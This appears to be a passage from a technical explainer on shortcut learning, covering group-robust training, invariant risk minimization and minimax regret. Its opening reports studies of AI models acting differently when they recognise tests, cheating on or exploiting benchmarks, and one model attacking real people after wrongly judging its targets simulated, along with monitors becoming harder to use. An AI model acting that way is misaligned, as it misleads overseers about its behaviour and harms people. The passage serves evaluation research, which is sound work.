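If the model behaves in use as it does in tests it doesn't recognise, the developer needs to know $b$, the rate of bad behaviour in those tests. With a measured rate of 2% across all tests, $b$ is at most 3.3% if the model recognises 40% of them, but could be as high as 20% if it recognises 90%. Recognition makes the test less informative, but it doesn't show the model behaves worse in use. If $b$ equals $a$, the rate in tests the model recognises, the test is accurate however often the model recognises it.

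Developers report how often models recognise tests more often than they report how this recognition affects behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated behaviour tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In 43% of transcripts, investigators judged that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the company published little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. This matters because, in the formula, $r$ alone gives no information about the gap between $a$ and $b$.

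Researchers can measure that gap by changing whether a model believes it is being tested. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a 2025 experiment on OpenAI models trained to avoid covert rule-breaking. Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. Part of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

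peralice ran a contrastive test on a newer model by adding one line to a task that invited cheating. The line told the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The author calls the work tentative, and this comparison covers a single environment. Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of the author's other purpose-built traps, but it did exploit weaknesses in an ordinary programming benchmark. A low score on obvious traps was thus a poor guide to its behaviour on a more realistic task.

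By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. Naming the wrong objective had the opposite effect from naming the right one. The gap between tests and production was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

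These findings conflict less with peralice's than they first appear to. The line added in that experiment mentioned a benchmark but also stated that it measured behaviour, which is close to naming the objective. In both cases, the model's interpretation of what the test rewards may matter more than the fact that it is a test. A model that treats a safety test as a measure of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

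A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Developers therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought its targets were simulated, since it may reach the same conclusion after deployment. The investigators recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault.

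Building tests from real use can make them harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, takes conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. This avoids many of the artificial signs of a test and covers the requests people actually make. It also resembles a held-out test drawn from last month's users. If a cue was reliable in nearly all of their conversations, a model that depends on it will score well when they are replayed, as it did on the test at the start of this section.

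Developers can also watch models after release, often by having a second model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected when it warned of the problem in May. Monitoring can still catch harmful actions that no test anticipated, but developers can't count on it to catch everything their tests miss.

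## Changing the data or the objective to rule out the shortcut

Because the original objective doesn't favour the animal rule over the background rule, engineers need information from elsewhere. They might record the background of each photograph, collect photographs in several countries, or train several different models and have someone choose among them. Their options depend mostly on how much they know about the shortcut.

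### Balancing the data when the shortcut is known

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, which became the standard benchmark for this problem. A network has to classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds after they have been pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, leaving 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handles worst.

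The simplest remedy is to discard pictures until the four groups are the same size. With 56 in each, only 224 pictures remain, less than 5% of the original number. Yet *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for a pretrained network adapted to a balanced subset. Adding cases in which the shortcut fails can also work, as it did with the blank and wrong X-rays that taught vision-language models to decline.

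Sagawa and colleagues kept all the pictures and changed the objective. Instead of the average loss, training minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of pictures in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so the network learns more from the groups it handles badly. The algorithm needs a group label for every training picture, but not for the pictures the network is later used on.

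| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal weight for each group | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Worst-group | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The worst-group model gains nearly 28 points on the worst group but loses 3.5 points on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where people use the model. Suppose that waterbirds on land are the worst group for both models, and that a share $q$ of the pictures in use are waterbirds on land added to the original mix. The worst-group model does better overall when $27.7q > 3.5(1-q)$, or once $q$ exceeds about 11%.

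The worst-group objective didn't work on its own. With ordinary settings, the networks labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so a network that recognised birds scored about the same as one that used the background and memorised the exceptions. This means the worst-group objective was also underspecified. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which few of the blond people are men, networks trained with either objective had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% at recognising blond hair.

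Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by penalising large weights much more heavily than usual, which prevented the networks from memorising. With this penalty, worst-group training reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. The same penalty lowered standard training's worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and getting them wrong added little to its average loss.

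They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group, since a network is more likely to memorise a small group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Giving every group equal weight is easier than worst-group training but less dependable. On MultiNLI, with groups based on the label and the presence of negation words, its accuracy on the worst group was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for worst-group training.

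### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the earlier layers often extract the core features even when the last layer gives them little weight. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

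One remedy is to train the network as usual, then replace its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of other images, balanced across groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method requires group labels only for the small set, and training the new layer takes minutes.

This network had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many birds, so Waterbirds alone is weak evidence that networks learn core features despite a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures that combine a digit with a car or a truck, as in the experiments on simplicity bias. A new last layer could identify the vehicle with high accuracy when the digit matched it 95% or 99% of the time, but was much less accurate when the digit always matched. Simplicity bias can make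 the last layer neglect a feature the network has learned, or it can keep the network from learning the feature properly. Retraining the last layer fixes only the first problem.

The method also had a limited effect on the bias toward texture. After its last layer was retrained on repainted pictures, an ImageNet network classified pictures by shape rather than texture 34% of the time, up from 21%, compared with 81% for a network trained entirely on such pictures. The retrained network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76% to 65%.

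### Few exceptions and missing labels

Waterbirds is a fairly easy test, because researchers know the shortcut and have labelled every picture. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested harder conditions. Most of their training sets had 800 pictures, with eight in each rare group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the versions with two rare groups and for Follicles, a small medical collection whose smallest group had 93 training pictures.

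| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Worst-group training | Added counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Tumour tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The method in the last column edits pictures until the model's label changes. A teacher then checks each edited picture. If the correct label hasn't changed, the edit must have altered something irrelevant, so the picture joins the training data with its original label. This method needs no group labels and had the most consistent results, but the comparison favours it. The teacher was a model trained on balanced data. An engineer with this problem wouldn't have such a teacher, though a human expert could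 take its place. Bender also helped develop the method. Last-layer retraining had to reuse pictures from the original training, which probably weakened it.

The validation sets had only two pictures from each rare group, so measured accuracy on each group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to choose good settings for any of the methods. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the pixels each model relied on, the technique that exposed the source tags on horse pictures. For four of the nine datasets, the resulting labels were too poor to use.

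*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that several shortcuts make the groups even smaller. If three independent cues each matched the label 95% of the time, all three would fail to match it in 0.0125% of pictures. A dataset the size of Waterbirds would probably contain one such picture or none.

Some methods need fewer labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that one of them, MAPLE, reaches 91.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds with group labels only for the validation images. Even these validation labels can be essential. Just Train Twice trains a model, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists its worst-group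 accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7% when researchers tune it with group labels and 71.2% when they don't, compared with 69.1% for standard training.

Their own method, MARLA, reached 90.1% without group labels. It gives more weight to pictures for which the original model gave the correct label a low probability, finds the features that vary most among them, and adjusts the last layer only for those features. It had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. However, it assumes that a shortcut misled the model on the low-probability pictures, and some of them may instead be mislabeled.

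### When the data come from several settings

If engineers don't know the shortcut but have data from several places, they can look for features whose relation to the label stays the same. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine one country where 80% of cows stand on grass and another where 90% do. Pooling the photographs hides this difference. Their method keeps the countries separate and looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the picture for which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible in every setting $e$:

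$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

A representation that contains only the background fails this condition. Suppose each country has equal numbers of cows and camels, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. The best classifier then assigns an 80% chance of showing a cow to a picture with grass in the first country and a 90% chance in the second, so no single classifier is best in both.

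The exact condition is too hard to enforce in a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_f\sum_e\left[R^e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the scores by a number $w$ slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that setting. A background classifier trained on the pooled photographs is 85% confident in its predictions. Its derivative is 0.087 in the first country, where it is too confident, and $-0.087$ in the second, where it isn't confident enough. These derivatives cancel in the pooled data, but their squares add to a positive number.

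Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if a linear model satisfies the condition in enough sufficiently different settings, it will also satisfy it in new ones. For 100 input features and a representation that keeps 10 combinations of them, the theorem requires more than 100 settings. Two were often enough in their experiments, but they had no proof for nonlinear networks.

The penalty can also fail in a simple case. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a classifier that isn't invariant could satisfy both parts of the objective. Suppose the animal's appearance indicates the right label 95% of the time in both countries, and its errors are independent of the background. An invariant classifier that always assigns 95% probability to the label indicated by the animal has a penalty of zero and a loss of 0.20 in each country. A second classifier assigns that label 99.3% probability when the background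 agrees with it and 71% when it doesn't. Its penalty is also zero, and its losses are 0.17 and 0.12, so it does better on the objective for every value of $\lambda$. If the background is right only 10% of the time in a third country, the second classifier's loss there is 0.52, while the invariant classifier's is still 0.20. Adding that country to the training data wouldn't raise the second classifier's penalty, because its derivative is zero however often the background is right.

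Two other failures are easier to see. If 85% of cows stand on grass in both countries, the background looks as invariant as the animal. If a network memorises its training pictures, its loss and the derivatives approach zero, as they did in worst-group training.

Results in practice are mixed. Gourabathina and colleagues found that the method raised worst-group accuracy on X-rays from 41.7% to 71.4% when patients' race was known during training. On two sets of hospital records, it did worse than standard training, scoring 89.9% against 93.3% on one and 64.7% against 72.1% on the other. It had no group labels for those records, so it may have lacked the distinct settings it needs.

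### Training several different models

Without group labels or separate settings, engineers can still find out which rules fit the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models at once and penalise them for relying on the same features. For each training picture $x$, they compute how each model's output would respond to small changes in the pixels. This gives a direction, the gradient $\nabla_x f$, and the penalty for two models is

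$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}=\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\,\nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

The penalty is 1 if the two models respond to exactly the same change in a picture and 0 if their gradients are perpendicular. A picture has so many pixels that models could easily keep this penalty low by differing only in how they respond to meaningless noise. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to the kinds of variation found in natural pictures, learned from unlabelled examples.

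In one test, three models gave the same answers to most training and validation questions about pictures but relied on different parts of each picture. The penalty may also reveal rules that changing the random seed alone would not.

Someone still has to choose a model. Engineers could use a few labelled photographs of cows on beaches to tell a model that uses the cow from one that uses the grass, or an expert could compare the features the models use. Teney and colleagues note that the right choice depends on the task. Shape is usually a better guide than colour for recognising objects, but colour may be better for traffic signs. The method therefore reduces how much outside information engineers need, because they only have to choose among a few finished models and don't have to name the shortcut before training.

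### Giving agents the situations that separate two goals

For an agent, the equivalent of a cow on a beach is a level where the intended and unintended goals require different actions. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, which is in the corner of 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average, so ordinary training may give little advantage to a mouse that looks for cheese instead.

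*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. This shortfall is its regret. For a policy $\pi$ (the agent's rule for acting) in level $\theta$, with average return $V$, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of up to 1 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so an opponent that selects levels for high regret will choose those mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese. Selecting levels for low reward would be less useful, because it could favor unsolvable mazes, where every mouse gets zero reward. Selecting for high regret avoids these mazes, since their regret is zero when no policy could do better. Like selecting for low reward, worst-group training can focus on a group whose pictures are too blurred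 for any model to label.

The paper proves that if the share of levels that separate the goals is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return pursues the wrong goal after deployment. But it also proves that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after deployment. This holds because an ideal policy that can observe the whole level has zero regret in every level, so a policy close to the optimum can't have large regret in any of them.

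This guarantee holds only if the training system can generate every kind of level the agent will meet, the reward is correct even in rare levels, and the opponent finds the levels with high regret. It therefore doesn't help with the reward models discussed earlier, whose errors are largest on unusual answers.

The researchers used three small maze games and varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that learned the right goal at 1%. The strongest version, which also edits levels to create similar ones, succeeded at every positive share in all three games. But it used the exact maximum reward for each level, which a program calculated by solving the maze.

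Without that help, the methods had to estimate the maximum from the agent's best result so far. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the agent rarely did well by chance in the separating levels, so the estimates were too low. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training. If separating levels never appeared, the methods succeeded only when the edits could create them.

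### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Developers of language models sometimes know that their training examples contain a bad pattern but can't afford to replace them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) leave the examples' answers unchanged and add to the prompts an instruction to produce the pattern. They remove the instruction when they test the model.

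Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. During training, they added an instruction saying that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

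The model can probably fit the examples by following the instruction instead of learning that ambiance always means a high rating. The prompts that presented insecure code as educational probably had a similar effect.

The method also worked on programming examples whose answers passed the visible test without solving the problem. After training only on such answers, Qwen 2 7B wrote more correct programs than before with two of the four instructions tested.

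As a side effect, the method made two of six models more likely to produce the bad behaviour when someone asked for it, and one of the two also became more willing to follow other harmful requests. The method's success also depended on small changes in wording. To reduce flattery, telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked well, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well. Preliminary tests suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. The researchers studied only fine-tuning on fixed examples, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

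### Shortcuts that the fix doesn't cover

Removing one shortcut may lead a network to use another, because networks use the next-simplest feature when the simplest is unavailable. Suppose that 95% of waterbird pictures have a photographer's tag and 95% of landbird pictures don't, whatever the background. A rule based on the tag would then be 95% accurate in all four Waterbirds groups. This is higher than the 91.4% from worst-group training, so an objective designed to rule out the background would favour the tag.

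Worst-group training can harm a group that engineers leave out. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any division of the population into groups contains at least one group for which this is a risk. If that group is omitted, either standard training is already optimal for the worst-group objective on the remaining groups, or some model that is optimal for that objective treats the omitted group worse than standard training would. The proof doesn't show that such harm is common. When the researchers used labels for only one identity group in a collection of online comments, worst-group training still raised the lowest accuracy across all the groups from 48% to between 63% and 67%, depending on which group they labelled.

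All of these methods assume something about where people will use the model. Balanced groups suit a setting where the background is uninformative. Invariant features suit a setting that differs from the training settings in the same ways that those settings differ from each other. Minimax regret covers only levels that the training system can generate. If the assumption is wrong, the method can make the model worse. For example, if users of a birdwatching app photographed birds in the same mix of places as the Waterbirds training pictures, worst-group training would raise the app's error rate from 3.0% to 6.5%.
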